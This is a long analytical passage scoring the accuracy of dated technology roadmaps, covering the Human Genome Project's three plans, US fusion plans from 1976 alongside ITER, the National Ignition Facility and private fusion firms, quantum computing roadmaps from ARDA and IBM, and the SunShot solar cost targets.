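Governments and a charity, the Wellcome Trust, paid for the Human Genome Project whether or not anybody could sell the result, an advantage that toolmakers considering 450 mm wafers lacked. The project's main aim was to read the order of the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, in human DNA. It finished in 2003, after three successive plans and two years ahead of its leaders' 1990 forecast. Some of its leaders also predicted when the sequence would change medicine, and those predictions have been less accurate.

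### Three plans in eight years

When the U.S. Department of Energy and National Institutes of Health wrote the first plan, experienced laboratories were spending $2 to $5 per finished base. At that price, sequencing the genome would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, but the budget for the whole project was about $3 billion, so the planners postponed most of the sequencing. By 1995 they wanted a genetic map, which places markers on the chromosomes according to how often people inherit them together, and a physical map, which measures the distance between markers in bases. They also wanted to cut the cost of sequencing to 50 cents per base, and they would not consider sequencing even one whole chromosome until then. They thought it "by no means certain" that improving existing methods would lower the cost enough, so the 2005 date depended on a reduction they could not guarantee.

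*A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project* (Collins and Galas, 1993) replaced the project's first five-year plan two years before it expired. The Department of Energy's summary, *Research Goals*, attributes the change to "unexpected progress," but the progress was uneven. The genetic map was on schedule, but the physical map was behind, and the new plan moved its target date from 1995 to 1998. Collins and Galas also warned that the genome would not be finished by 2005 unless the agencies immediately put $100 million a year into sequencing technology. They dropped a target of 600 trainees a year because there weren't enough places to train them.

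The third plan, in October 1998, brought the finishing date forward to 2003 and added a less accurate "working draft", due by the end of 2001. About 6 per cent of the sequence was finished at the time. At the laboratories' existing capacity of about 90 million bases a year, the rest would have taken some 30 years, so the new date assumed that capacity would grow very rapidly.

| Plan | Target | Due | Result |
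|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Genetic map with 600 to 1,500 markers | 1995 | 3,000 markers in September 1994 |
| 1990 | Physical map with a marker about every 100,000 bases | 1995, later 1998 | done by October 1998 |
| 1990 | Sequencing at $0.50 per base | 1995 | about $0.50 in October 1998 |
| 1993 | 80 million bases sequenced, all species | 1998 | 291 million by October 1998 |
| 1998 | Working draft of 90% of the genome | end of 2001 | June 2000 |
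| 1998 | 500 million bases a year at under $0.25 each | 2003 | over 1,400 million at under $0.09 in November 2002 |
| 1998 | Map of 100,000 single-letter differences between people | 2003 | 3.7 million in February 2003 |
| 1998 | Finished sequence | end of 2003 | April 2003 |

The intermediate dates were less accurate than the final one. The physical map was up to three years late on a five-year forecast, and the draft came 18 months early on a forecast of just over three years. Both count as misses under the usual 30 per cent window, while the finished sequence counts as a hit against both the 1990 and the 1998 dates. The milestone of 50 cents per base was probably late too, although large centres may have reached it before October 1998. In simple models of multi-step projects, a programme that misses its early milestones should also miss the later ones, but this project met its final date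 because sequencing sped up so much towards the end.

In 2003 NHGRI announced that the project had met or surpassed all its goals, but this was true only of the revised goals. The 1990 target for trainees had disappeared by 1993, and the physical map had a new target date.

### What counted as complete

The 1990 plan's goals included the "complete sequence of human DNA". A footnote to the 1998 plan allowed gaps by limiting the standard to DNA that scientists could reliably clone and sequence with the technology of the time. The planners expected this to exclude the centromeres, the highly repetitive regions where the two copies of a dividing chromosome are joined. According to *The Human Genome Project Aims for 2003* (1998), a journal's report on the plan, several members of the committee reviewing it worried that without a more detailed definition the project could declare the sequence complete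 when 2003 arrived. In *The Human Genome Project*, Collins, Morgan and Patrinos (2003) described the target more narrowly still, as 95 per cent of the part of the genome that contains genes.

The 2003 sequence covered about 92 per cent of the genome, according to the NHGRI fact sheet *Human Genome Project*, leaving roughly 240 million bases unread. A separate group, the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, announced the first complete sequence in March 2022. The project met its 1990 forecast of 15 years by its own standard, but taken literally, the forecast was 17 years too early.

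The planners published the narrower definition five years before they had to meet it. But the project's leaders had set the original date eight years before publishing that definition, and limiting the goal to "current technology" let sequencers finish without solving the hardest problem. NHGRI acknowledged in 2003 that closing the gaps would take new technologies and individual research projects, not more industrial-scale sequencing. Sequencers finished what an existing method could read two years early, but the rest of the genome needed a new method and took another 19 years.

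The project's leaders also had some choice about the month. The Scientist's *The Long Road to Complete the Human Genome Project* notes that they timed the April 2003 announcement for the 50th anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix.

### Why the main date held

The most important cause was probably that a working method already existed. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian point out in *Implications of the Genome Project for Medical Science* that every genome project up to then had used the same basic technique, which Frederick Sanger developed in the 1970s. It makes copies of a DNA fragment that stop at different bases, then sorts the copies by length to reveal the order of the bases. In case Sanger's technique never became cheap enough, the 1990 planners also supported very different approaches, such as imaging DNA with scanning tunnelling microscopes. Researchers were able to cut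 costs without replacing the technique, by using better enzymes and dyes, more automation, and machines that sorted the copies in thin capillaries. Capillaries were on the planners' 1990 list of new approaches, so some of the backup work proved useful.

The work also divided into similar units, so twenty centres in six countries could sequence different stretches of DNA at the same time. Adding machines and staff therefore increased output fairly directly. But Collins and colleagues recall that attempts to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year had nearly always failed. In February 1999 the centres still agreed to a roughly tenfold increase within months, to have the draft ready by spring 2000. The new capillary machines performed poorly at first, but the centres announced the draft on 26 June 2000, days after spring ended.

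Because every centre produced the same thing, DNA sequence, managers received weekly counts of finished bases and could compare centres on cost. A laboratory looking for the cause of a disease has no equivalent number to report, and its managers can't tell from a year without results whether it is close to an answer or taking the wrong approach.

Funding was steady but fell short of what the planners had assumed. DOE reported that the American programme received about $170 million in fiscal year 1994. The planners had estimated it would need $247 million. Strictly read, the condition attached to the 2005 forecast was never met in those years. The project still finished early, at a cost of $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars, so the original estimates must have contained some slack.

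The effect of competition is harder to judge. In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter and the instrument maker Perkin-Elmer announced the venture that became Celera Genomics, which planned to sequence the genome by 2003. Within months the public project adopted the same target year. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of the project, admitted that the private plans had a "crystallizing effect" but said he would have gone ahead even if Celera had dropped out. Richard Gibbs, who worked at one of the sequencing centres, said the public project had been ready for such a move for some time, but many people in the private sector didn't believe this.

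Even if the project finished two years early entirely because of competition from Celera, it would otherwise have finished in 2005, as forecast in 1990. Competition can therefore explain why the project was early, but not why the 1990 forecast was roughly right. Competition probably had more influence on the timing of the draft sequence. Collins and colleagues name Celera, and the fear that scientists would have to pay to see the sequence, among the reasons for bringing the draft forward by 18 months.

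Collins and colleagues give much of the credit to explicit milestones and to the staff who tracked them. They were judging their own management, but they describe real consequences, such as NIH phasing out centres that fell behind on output and cost. They also planned to reassign unfinished stretches of DNA to other centres if necessary, though no problem was serious enough to require it.

Celera's draft, announced on the same day as the public one, suggests that by 2000 an organisation with enough machines could sequence most of the genome without a 15-year plan, although Celera could also use the public project's free data. The plans probably mattered more in the early 1990s, when they directed money to maps and cheaper sequencing and kept laboratories from starting on whole chromosomes too soon. They helped make a reliable date possible, but the 15 years was a round number rather than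 a calculation from the individual steps.

### The same leaders on medicine

*Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project* (Collins, 1999) described an imaginary patient in 2010, a 23-year-old smoker named John with high cholesterol. John takes 15 genetic tests and learns that he has a 70 per cent lifetime risk of coronary artery disease. His doctor then prescribes preventive drugs chosen to suit his genes, which bring the risk down to normal. Around 2000, Collins also listed predictions for 2010 and later decades.

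For these predictions, he had no measure of progress comparable to a count of finished bases. Collins, McKusick and Jegalian acknowledged that scientists had a quite limited understanding of the molecular basis of most common diseases. They reported that researchers expected five to ten genes, perhaps more, to be involved in diabetes. By 2010, researchers had found many variants linked to common diseases, but together these explained only a small fraction of inherited risk.

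The table compares some of the predictions with later assessments, mainly by experts whom GEN, a biotechnology magazine, consulted in 2021.

| Prediction from about 2000 | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive tests for a dozen conditions | 2010 | met, though many tests predicted little |
| US ban on genetic discrimination | 2010 | met |
| Successful gene therapy for a few conditions | 2010 | late: first US approvals in 2017 and 2019 |
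| Genetic tests before prescribing, as standard for many drugs | 2020 | late: still relatively rare in 2021 |
| Every tumour analysed genetically and treated accordingly | 2020 | partly met by 2021 |
| A person's genome for under $1,000 | 2030 | 16 years early: Illumina claimed it in 2014 |

Whether the project's predictions came true depends heavily on which ones are counted. Collins (2010), in *Has the revolution arrived?*, reprinted six of his predictions for that year and judged all of them true "with some caveats". Most were about what would be available or permitted, and one was that access to genetic medicine would remain unequal. None required patients to become healthier. In the same article he conceded that the project had not yet directly affected most people's health care, so their experience was much further from John's than the six predictions he judged true suggest. Wade (2010),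 in *A Decade Later, Genetic Map Yields Few New Cures*, reported that medicine had yet to see any large part of the promised benefits. Joyner and Paneth (2019), in *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, concluded that the predictions in the 1999 lecture had not come true.

The expected wait also did not get shorter. Collins and McKusick (2001), in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science*, expected genetic prediction of disease to reach mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so". Nine years later, Collins told HealthDay, a health news service, that most of the revolution lay 10 to 20 years ahead. Japanese experts' expected wait for treatments to stop cancer spreading did not get shorter either.

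Collins made both sets of forecasts at about the same time, so a difference in general optimism or ability cannot explain why he did better on sequencing, but funding might. He controlled a large budget for sequencing, whereas the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention, a US public health office, replied to the 1999 lecture that there was little investment in the studies needed to make John's treatment possible by 2010. The medical predictions were also partly meant to inspire. Eric Green, a later director of NHGRI, told GEN that the project's success had encouraged people to use bold predictions in this way. The two kinds of forecast differed greatly in accuracy, but the comparison can't separate the effect of a known route from the effects of funding and a detailed plan.

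Forecasts made without a known route can also be too late, as happened with the $1,000 genome. Sanger's technique, even much improved, was far too expensive, and in 2003 NHGRI called for new technologies to reach that price without setting a date. Machines that read huge numbers of fragments in parallel soon arrived and helped to cut the cost of sequencing about 14,000-fold between 1999 and 2009. Illumina announced the $1,000 genome in 2014, so Collins's original 30-year forecast of 2030 was 16 years too late, well outside the nine-year window. In 2010, with the new machines in use and the price falling steeply, he had correctly predicted that it would take three to five years.

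## Fusion power plans from 1976 to today

The genome project finished early although its American programme received less money than the planners had assumed. The 1976 US fusion programme received only about 29 per cent of the money its planners had assumed over two decades, and nobody has built the power plant they scheduled for 1998. Supporters of the plan are largely right that the government never tried it, but governments have since paid for two other large fusion projects, and both fell at least ten years behind their target dates.

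### What fusion has to achieve

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to reach about 100 million degrees. Engineers either hold it in magnetic fields, most often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, or use lasers to compress a tiny pellet so quickly that it burns before it flies apart. Developers first have to get more energy out of the fuel than they put in to heat it, a point called scientific breakeven. They then need a demonstration plant that supplies electricity, and finally a commercial plant that can compete on price. Breakeven is still a long way from a power plant. In 2023, JET, a large tokamak in England, produced fusion power equal to about 33 per cent of the heat put into the fuel. John Holdren, a former White House science adviser, calculates in the Belfer Center's *Notes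 on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024) that this fusion power would have generated only about a seventieth of the electricity the machine was using.

### The 1976 plan

The U.S. Energy Research and Development Administration described one version of the plan in detail, a sequence of tokamaks. The Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton would start in 1981, followed by a larger machine in 1985, an experimental reactor producing net electricity in 1991, and the demonstration plant in 1998. A separate reactor for testing materials and engineering was due in 1988.

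The planners also worked backwards from the demonstration plant. They divided it into 21 elements, from the physics of the hot fuel to maintenance, and scheduled four increasingly demanding tests for most of them. They described the plan as "not a roadmap to be followed blindly to the end goal". They planned to rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor in 1979. Good results would bring the plant forward to 1995, and disappointing ones could delay it to 2005. If the tokamak failed, other magnetic designs might lead to a plant in 2004 or 2007.

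The date also depended on which of five funding levels the government chose. The dates in the table come from GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a report to Congress by the government's auditors, and the costs come from the plan itself.

| Funding level | Demonstration plant | Cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| I. Level of effort research | no date, perhaps never | no total |
| II. Moderately expanding | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
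| III. Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV. Accelerated | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V. Maximum effective effort | 1990 | $20.1 billion |

On these figures, the slower level II plan would have cost more in total than level IV, because the laboratories cost a lot to run each year. But it would have needed less money in any one year, and Congress decides budgets a year at a time.

### Planned and actual budgets

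*Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg 2000) lists what Congress appropriated each year. The table converts some of those figures to 1978 dollars and compares them with level III.

| Fiscal year | Planned | Appropriated | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | $410 million | $325 million | 79% |
| 1985 | $686 million | $273 million | 40% |
| 1990 | $746 million | $173 million | 23% |
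| 1995 | $1,041 million | $168 million | 16% |
| 1978 to 1998 | $15.5 billion | $4.5 billion | 29% |

In 1978 and 1979 the programme received slightly more than level II required. By 1990 it was receiving less than a third of the level II budget.

The administration had chosen a slower pace from the start. In 1976, the year of the plan, officials told a congressional committee that a demonstration plant could not be ready before 2005 to 2010. The committee called this delay unacceptable and authorised more money. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a target of 2000 for a demonstration plant, but never appropriated the funds. The U.S. Department of Energy (1985) then changed the programme's priorities, citing new energy and economic circumstances.

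The next date also depended on a budget increase that never happened. In 1990 an expert committee recommended 2025 for a demonstration plant, assuming that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million in 1996, and the department turned the programme into a scientific one with no date for a plant. According to Fusion Energy Base, an industry website, the department did not create an Office of Fusion separate from its science office until November 2025.

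### What the 1998 date is worth

Stephen Dean chaired the committee that wrote the 1976 plan. In *Fifty years of U.S. fusion research* (2002), he blames "a weak-willed government" and points out that after TFTR the United States built none of the major machines that were supposed to follow it. This is a reasonable defence of the planners. The lack of a fusion plant doesn't by itself show that they misjudged the engineering, because they never got to attempt most of it.

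The same defence would protect almost any date, since a forecast that assumes a budget nobody will provide can never be proved wrong. Some parts of the 1976 forecast can still be checked, because the planners said what would happen with less money and the first machine did get built.

After 1979, funding stayed below level II. For budgets that small, the planners expected a demonstration plant sometime after 2005, or never. They have been right so far, but this is weak evidence of skill, since anyone who thought fusion was impossible would have made the same prediction.

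TFTR is a better test. According to GAO's table, the planners expected to prove scientific feasibility in 1981 at every funding level except the lowest, so the date hardly depended on funding. Officials told GAO that limited funding had delayed TFTR, but it first ran in December 1982, about 18 months after the planned date. For a five-year forecast, that is at the edge of the usual 30 per cent window. However, TFTR never reached breakeven, the result the planners expected from it. Rowberg reports that by 2000 the best tokamaks had produced about 0.6 times as much fusion power as the heating they received. No magnetic machine had passed breakeven by mid-2026, so the planners' date for that result was at least 45 years too early.

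Part of the reason is that researchers found in the early 1980s that the harder they heated the fuel, the faster it lost heat. A German team soon discovered a way to run a tokamak that reduced the loss. The 1976 planners had listed how heat escapes from larger and hotter machines as an open problem, and TFTR was partly meant to study it, but they could not know what the answer would be or how long it would take to find.

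The auditors made a similar objection in 1979, saying it was premature to assume that researchers had identified all the problems, since parts of the work were still basic research. They could also point to failed forecasts. In the 1950s, researchers had predicted a demonstration reactor within ten years, and in 1970, officials had told Congress that they would prove magnetic fusion feasible by 1980. Experts from the electricity industry also doubted that anything as complex as a tokamak would make a practical power plant.

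Robert Hirsch, who started work on the 1976 plan while running the US programme, later agreed with those experts. In *Fusion Research* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), he argues that tokamaks will almost certainly fail commercially. He cites sudden losses of control that could damage the machine, radiation that would force operators to replace parts, and the machine's size. Engineers calculated in 1994 that the core of a planned test reactor would weigh over 60 times as much as a comparable conventional nuclear core. If Hirsch is right, full funding might have produced a demonstration plant that no electricity company wanted to copy.

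The funding shortfall was also fairly predictable. A forecaster in 1990 had good reason to doubt the funding for the 2025 target, because two earlier US targets, 1998 and 2000, had already lost the budgets they depended on. No fusion power plant arrived by any of the three dates. Rowberg thinks Congress changed its attitude when it realised that commercial fusion was still several decades away. Slow progress therefore helped to cause the low budgets that people now use to excuse it, though cheaper energy and general budget cuts also played a part.

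### ITER had the money

ITER is a tokamak that the European Union, the United States, China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea are building in southern France. Its designers want it to release 500 megawatts of fusion heat, ten times the power used to heat its plasma, but it will not generate electricity. The partners signed the agreement to build it in 2006, after years of negotiation, and have revised the schedule three times since.

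| Schedule | First operation | Wait from then | Deuterium-tritium fusion | Wait from then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | 10 years | – | – |
| 2010 | 2019 | 9 years | 2027 | 17 years |
| 2016 | 2025 | 9 years | 2035 | 19 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 10 years | 2039 | 15 years |

Over 18 years, the expected wait for first operation did not shrink. If the 2034 date holds, the earlier schedules will have been 18, 15 and 9 years too early, when the allowed error was about three years. This comparison is a little harsh, because the earlier dates were for a brief test of an incomplete machine, and in 2024 the managers decided to start with a more complete one. The date for deuterium-tritium fusion, the experiment's main purpose, has moved less since 2016. If that fusion begins in 2039, the 2016 forecast of 2035 will count as a hit, though mainly because a 19-year horizon allows nearly six years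 of error.

Most of the delay so far has come from manufacturing and organisation rather than unexpected behaviour of the fuel. The partners make their parts at home and send them to France, where about a million have to fit together. Welding left some sections of the vacuum vessel slightly out of shape, and engineers found cracks in cooling pipes. The pandemic also slowed the work. Several of the parts that had to be ready at the same time had never been made at that size before.

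The partners kept paying even as the cost rose. Feore (2026) reports in *Brussels bets on fusion power* that by October 2025 the estimated cost of Europe's contribution had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. A cancelled budget therefore can't explain these delays, though it can explain much of the delay in the 1976 plan.

Assembly has recently gone better. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), workers installed the sixth of the nine modules that form the machine's core in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the current schedule, and expect to install the last about a year later. This is good evidence that they have learned to install modules, but weaker evidence about 2034, because they still have to join the modules, connect everything else and make the whole machine work.

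### The National Ignition Facility

On 5 December 2022, the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, reached its goal and became the first laboratory to get more energy from fusion than it delivered to the target. Its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules.

In 1975, officials told Congress that they would reach laser breakeven in fiscal year 1978. In 1979, GAO reported a new estimate of 1984 to 1988, with a larger laser called Nova. The National Ignition Facility opened in 2009, and its managers aimed for ignition by the end of September 2012.

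| Forecast | Date for breakeven or ignition | Timing error |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 1978 | +44 years |
| 1979 | 1984 to 1988 | +34 years from the latest date |
| National Ignition Facility | 2012 | +10 years |

Even if we date the last forecast to 2005, when the ignition campaign was taking shape, its window was only about two years. The campaign had its laser, its budget and detailed computer simulations, but the pellets did not compress as evenly as the simulations predicted. GAO's auditors had warned in 1979 that tiny irregularities on a pellet could spoil its compression. Researchers spent another ten years changing the targets and the laser pulses before they succeeded.

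In Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always '10 Years Away'?* (2026), Tammy Ma, of the laboratory that runs the facility, says the facility has now achieved ignition ten times. Its best shot released 8.6 megajoules, but Holdren estimates that this could generate only about an eightieth of the electricity the shot used. The laser fires at most a few times a day, whereas a power plant would need about ten shots a second. Since the facility was built mainly for weapons research, it is fairer to judge its managers on the date for ignition than on progress towards a power plant.

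### Private companies' dates

Private companies now provide much of the money for fusion. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (2026), on the website nuclear-news, reports that start-ups raised a record $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, compared with $3.3 billion in all of 2025. It also reports that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes. A few of the dates the companies set have already passed.

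| Company | Forecast | Made in | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | prototype reactor in 2019 | 2014 | no prototype |
| Helion | net electricity in 2024 | 2021 | not achieved |
| General Fusion | demonstration machine in England running in 2025 | 2021 | not built |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | net fusion energy from its SPARC tokamak in 2025 | 2021 | later moved to 2027 |
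| Helion | electricity for Microsoft in 2028 | 2023 | not yet due |

The first two predictions were wrong. The next two are due by the end of 2026, and neither company is likely to meet its date. These are a few prominent promises, not a fair sample, and most companies have given dates in the 2030s, which nobody can score yet. Companies have a reason to name early dates, since investors are more likely to pay for a reactor they expect to see within ten years.

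There is an argument that these companies will do better than governments did. In *Fusion power's future*, Turchi (2022) recalls that people also used to joke that electric rocket engines were always 30 years away, and hundreds of spacecraft now use them. He thinks it helped that engineers could build and test new versions quickly, and that smaller, cheaper fusion machines might allow the same. Holdren, however, would bet against a successful commercial fusion reactor before 2050.

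New dates are also easy to misread. The European Commission published a fusion strategy on 2 December 2026. Feore explains that its 2034 date is for having regulations, finance and an industrial framework in place so that companies can build the first plants, not for generating electricity. But the headline of The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) gives 2034 as the date for power plants and pilot facilities. Anyone who scores the strategy from that headline in 2034 may wrongly record that the Commission missed a forecast for power plants.

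### Always 30 years away?

The joke that fusion is always 30 years away has a basis in real forecasts. In 1968, the researcher David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might supply the grid 20 to 30 years after that, or by about 2003 at the latest (Temming, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*).

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the joke that fusion is always decades away. They recorded the estimated wait for fusion in 45 publications from the mid-1980s to 2022, then fitted one trend for a demonstration plant and another for a commercial plant. The table shows the expected wait for a demonstration plant on the fitted trend and the date it implies.

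| Approximate year | Expected wait | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that progress is accelerating and that the joke about fusion always being decades away is wrong. The arrival date implied by forecasts did stop moving between 2012 and 2022. That could mean forecasters had become accurate, or only more optimistic, and several of the later publications repeat companies' own promises.

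The fusion data are too sparse to show whether roadmaps predict arrival dates better. The collection has only one forecast of a demonstration plant made before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was "10 or 20 years away", so the figure for 1992 depends heavily on it. At least ten entries quote some version of the old joke that fusion is always decades away. Takeda and colleagues treated the number of years in the joke as the writer's own expectation, even though one of the writers was trying to refute the joke.

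The straight-line trends are not statistically significant (p = 0.21 for a demonstration plant and 0.17 for a commercial one), although the curved ones are. According to the results table, the expected wait fell by 2.5 years per decade for a demonstration plant and 4.3 for a commercial one, but the paper's text swaps these two figures. Even if the trends are real, they are far slower than the ten years per decade we would see if forecasters had been right all along.

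Turchi recalls that the predicted wait for a reactor grew during his 60 years in the field. He heard that it was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away when it was 20 years old, and so on. These are his recollections rather than a scored set of forecasts, but they fit the pattern that Laplace's rule predicts.

### What listing the steps achieved

The 1976 planners' list of steps was more useful than their predicted arrival date. In it, they told Congress that a small budget might never lead to a plant, and they identified heat loss as a problem before it delayed the tokamak. The list also gave managers points at which to drop a failing design.

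But the list did not guarantee money for the next machine. Unlike a chipmaker, a fusion laboratory that completed one step had nothing new to sell, and its main reward was the chance to ask for a larger budget. The planners also could not correct their estimates quickly, as the genome project's managers could with their weekly counts of finished bases. Each large fusion machine took years to build, and researchers learned only afterward whether the next step still made sense.

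It would have helped if the planners had given separate probabilities for finishing each machine on time, getting the hoped-for result from it, and keeping the budget. Suppose they had given each of the four main tokamaks a 90 per cent chance of being finished on time, each of the three results needed along the way a 70 per cent chance, and full funding a 25 per cent chance, with each probability assuming success up to that point. The chance of a demonstration plant by 1998 would then have been about 6 per cent (0.9⁴ × 0.7³ × 0.25). These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how planners could be fairly confident about every machine and still have little reason to expect the last one on time.

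## Roadmaps for quantum computers, energy costs and vaccines

The chip, genome and fusion plans differ in so many ways that we can't tell which difference mattered most. Plans for quantum computers, solar power, hydrogen cars and a malaria vaccine add more dates to compare. Each is a prominent public plan that named a year and a result outsiders can check, and the selection deliberately includes well-known successes and failures. Their success rate therefore can't be used to estimate how often roadmaps in general are right. Comparing goals within one plan is more useful, because those goals share the same authors and format.

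### The first quantum computing roadmap

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be 0, 1 or a combination of both. Qubits lose their state easily, so engineers combine several physical qubits into one "logical" qubit whose errors the machine can detect and correct. A machine is fault-tolerant if it can keep errors under control throughout a long calculation.

In December 2002, a panel of physicists published a roadmap for ARDA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, and updated it in 2004. Their goal for 2007 was to encode a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly and transfer its state to another set of physical qubits. Their goal for 2012 was to use a code with one layer of error correction inside another. The code would take about 50 physical qubits and allow several logical qubits to run a simple algorithm.

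The panel's plan compared the main ways of building qubits, such as trapped ions and superconducting circuits, and marked how far each one met a list of requirements. One mark meant that nobody knew a viable approach, as the red cells did in the chip roadmaps.

Neither goal was met on time. In 2011, physicists in Innsbruck repeatedly corrected only one of the two basic types of error in three trapped ions. A team at Honeywell repeatedly corrected both types in 2021, 14 years after the target date. IBM announced a 50-qubit prototype in 2017, five years after the panel wanted a machine of that size to run error-corrected algorithms. In December 2023, a team led by Harvard physicists ran algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits, but handled errors mostly by detecting them and discarding the affected runs. Even if that counts as meeting the 2012 goal, the timing error is +11 years on a ten-year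 horizon.

By then, experts had become more careful about dates. The National Academies' *Quantum Computing* (2019) described machines with tens of qubits and said a fully error-corrected machine appeared to be "far off".

### IBM's processors

IBM (2020) published a much shorter roadmap than the ARDA panel's. It listed three processors, one for each of the next three years, with the main engineering changes each would need. IBM (2022) then added machines made by linking several chips. The table scores both sets of dates to late 2026.

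| Device | Date set in | Due | Result | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eagle, 127 qubits | 2020 | 2021 | 2021 | 0 |
| Osprey, 433 qubits | 2020 | 2022 | 2022 | 0 |
| Condor, 1,121 qubits | 2020 | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Heron, 133 qubits | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 | 0 |
| Three linked Flamingo chips, 1,386 qubits | 2022 | 2024 | link demonstrated, no such system | at least +2 years |
| Three linked Kookaburra chips, 4,158 qubits | 2022 | 2025 | not built | at least +1 year |

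IBM built each single-chip processor in the year it had named. The linked systems count as misses, because a forecast made two or three years ahead must be accurate to within less than a year to succeed. IBM (2024) described Flamingo as a demonstration of the connectors between chips, and Kookaburra as a "concept" for linking distant qubits on one chip. Scoring the roadmap by code name could therefore count machines very different from those in the 2022 plan as successes. IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing* lists processors with 120 to 156 qubits as available to customers.

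IBM has also changed its plan for the next linked machine. Holwerda (2026), in *IBM to offer access to a dual-processor quantum system in 2027*, quotes a report that IBM has cut the number of Nighthawk processors it will link in 2027 from nine to two. Each processor will be larger, so the total number of qubits will stay about the same. Dotson (2026), in *IBM Quantum announces upcoming Nighthawk r3 processor designed to execute 10,000 operations*, gives 520 qubits for each processor and 1,040 for the pair. If IBM delivers the machine in 2027, its original forecast for that year will have been about right on the number of qubits but wrong on the number of linked processors.

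### Counting qubits and getting useful results

A company can schedule a chip with a given number of qubits roughly as chipmakers schedule a new memory chip, because it decides the design, pays for the factory and announces the result. It has much less control over whether the qubits are good enough to be useful.

Condor is the clearest example. In 2020 IBM called it an "inflection point" that would mark its ability to implement error correction, and hoped it would be complex enough to explore problems it could solve more efficiently than ordinary supercomputers. Fortune (2020) wrote that it could be IBM's first truly useful quantum computer for businesses. Condor arrived on time with all 1,121 qubits, but IBM's *The hardware and software for the era of quantum utility is here* (2023) reported that it performed about as well as the 433-qubit Osprey. IBM's best-performing processor was the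 much smaller Heron.

IBM then changed its measure of progress from the number of qubits to the number of gates, or basic operations, a processor can run before errors overwhelm the result. This is a better milestone because adding poor qubits doesn't help a machine meet it. According to Dotson, the processor IBM released in September 2026 can run more than 7,500 gates.

The forecasts of usefulness were too optimistic, and they are harder to score. Tom's Hardware's *IBM Announces 127-qubit “Eagle” Quantum Processor* said the roadmap aimed for quantum advantage, meaning a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers, as early as 2023. IBM published a promising experiment that year, but Quantum Outpost, a website that tracks such claims, notes that ordinary computers caught up within a year. IBM's *Quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* announced three stronger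 demonstrations in July 2026, and Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, reports that the scientists challenged others to disprove them. If the demonstrations stand, the three-year forecast clearly missed, with a timing error of +3 years.

None of these is a fault-tolerant computer. In one of the July demonstrations, researchers ran a calculation on 70 logical qubits and kept only the runs that passed the error checks. This works for a short calculation, but in a long one almost every run would contain an error, so the machine has to repair errors while it runs.

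IBM has planned since 2023 to build a fault-tolerant quantum computer in 2029. The machine, called Starling, should run 100 million gates on 200 qubits, and IBM (2026) says the project is on course. The date has not moved in three years, so the expected wait has halved, which is better than fusion forecasters managed. The date also fits IBM's less specific statement in 2020 that a fault-tolerant machine felt achievable within the coming decade. However, the planned design has changed. In its 2020 roadmap, IBM looked towards processors with more than a million qubits, whereas Starling relies on a newer error-correcting code that needs far fewer physical qubits for each logical one.

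Outside experts have yet to decide whether Starling will work. In October 2026 DARPA, the US defence research agency, selected IBM for the third stage of a programme in which, according to IBM (2026), independent experts test whether a company can build a fault-tolerant machine. Competing hardware is also improving. Hughes (2026) reports in *'A new record in quantum error correction'* that a processor made by IBM's rival Quantinuum achieved a failure rate of 0.0005 per cent. Several companies are trying different kinds of qubit, and fault-tolerant computing will arrive if any one of them succeeds.

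### Solar power

The US Department of Energy launched the SunShot Initiative in 2011 to make solar electricity competitive without subsidies by 2020. It set separate targets for large power stations, business premises and homes. The department's *New Solar Opportunities for a New Decade* gives the starting costs and those in 2017, and *SunShot Price Targets Are Hit Three Years Early* (Wagman, 2017) gives the two targets that had not yet been met.

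| Cost per kilowatt-hour | At the start | Target for 2020 | In 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations | 28 cents | 6 cents | 6 cents |
| Businesses | 40 cents | 8 cents | 11 cents |
| Homes | 52 cents | 10 cents | 16 cents |

Power stations reached their target in 2017, as the US Department of Energy's *2020 Utility-Scale Solar Goal Achieved* (2017) announced. The target was a success, but treated as a forecast with a nine-year horizon, it narrowly missed, because it was met three years early (a timing error of −3) and the window was 2.7 years. Earlier forecasts of energy costs, whether from models or expert judgment, also mostly underestimated progress.

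SunShot's target of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour was clear, but the date it was met depended on the location used in the calculation. According to Greentech Media's *DOE Officially Marks SunShot’s $1 per Watt Goal for Utility-Scale Solar*, the Department of Energy calculated the cost without subsidies and for the average climate of Kansas City, Missouri. A power station in Arizona would have reached 6 cents sooner, and one in Maine later.

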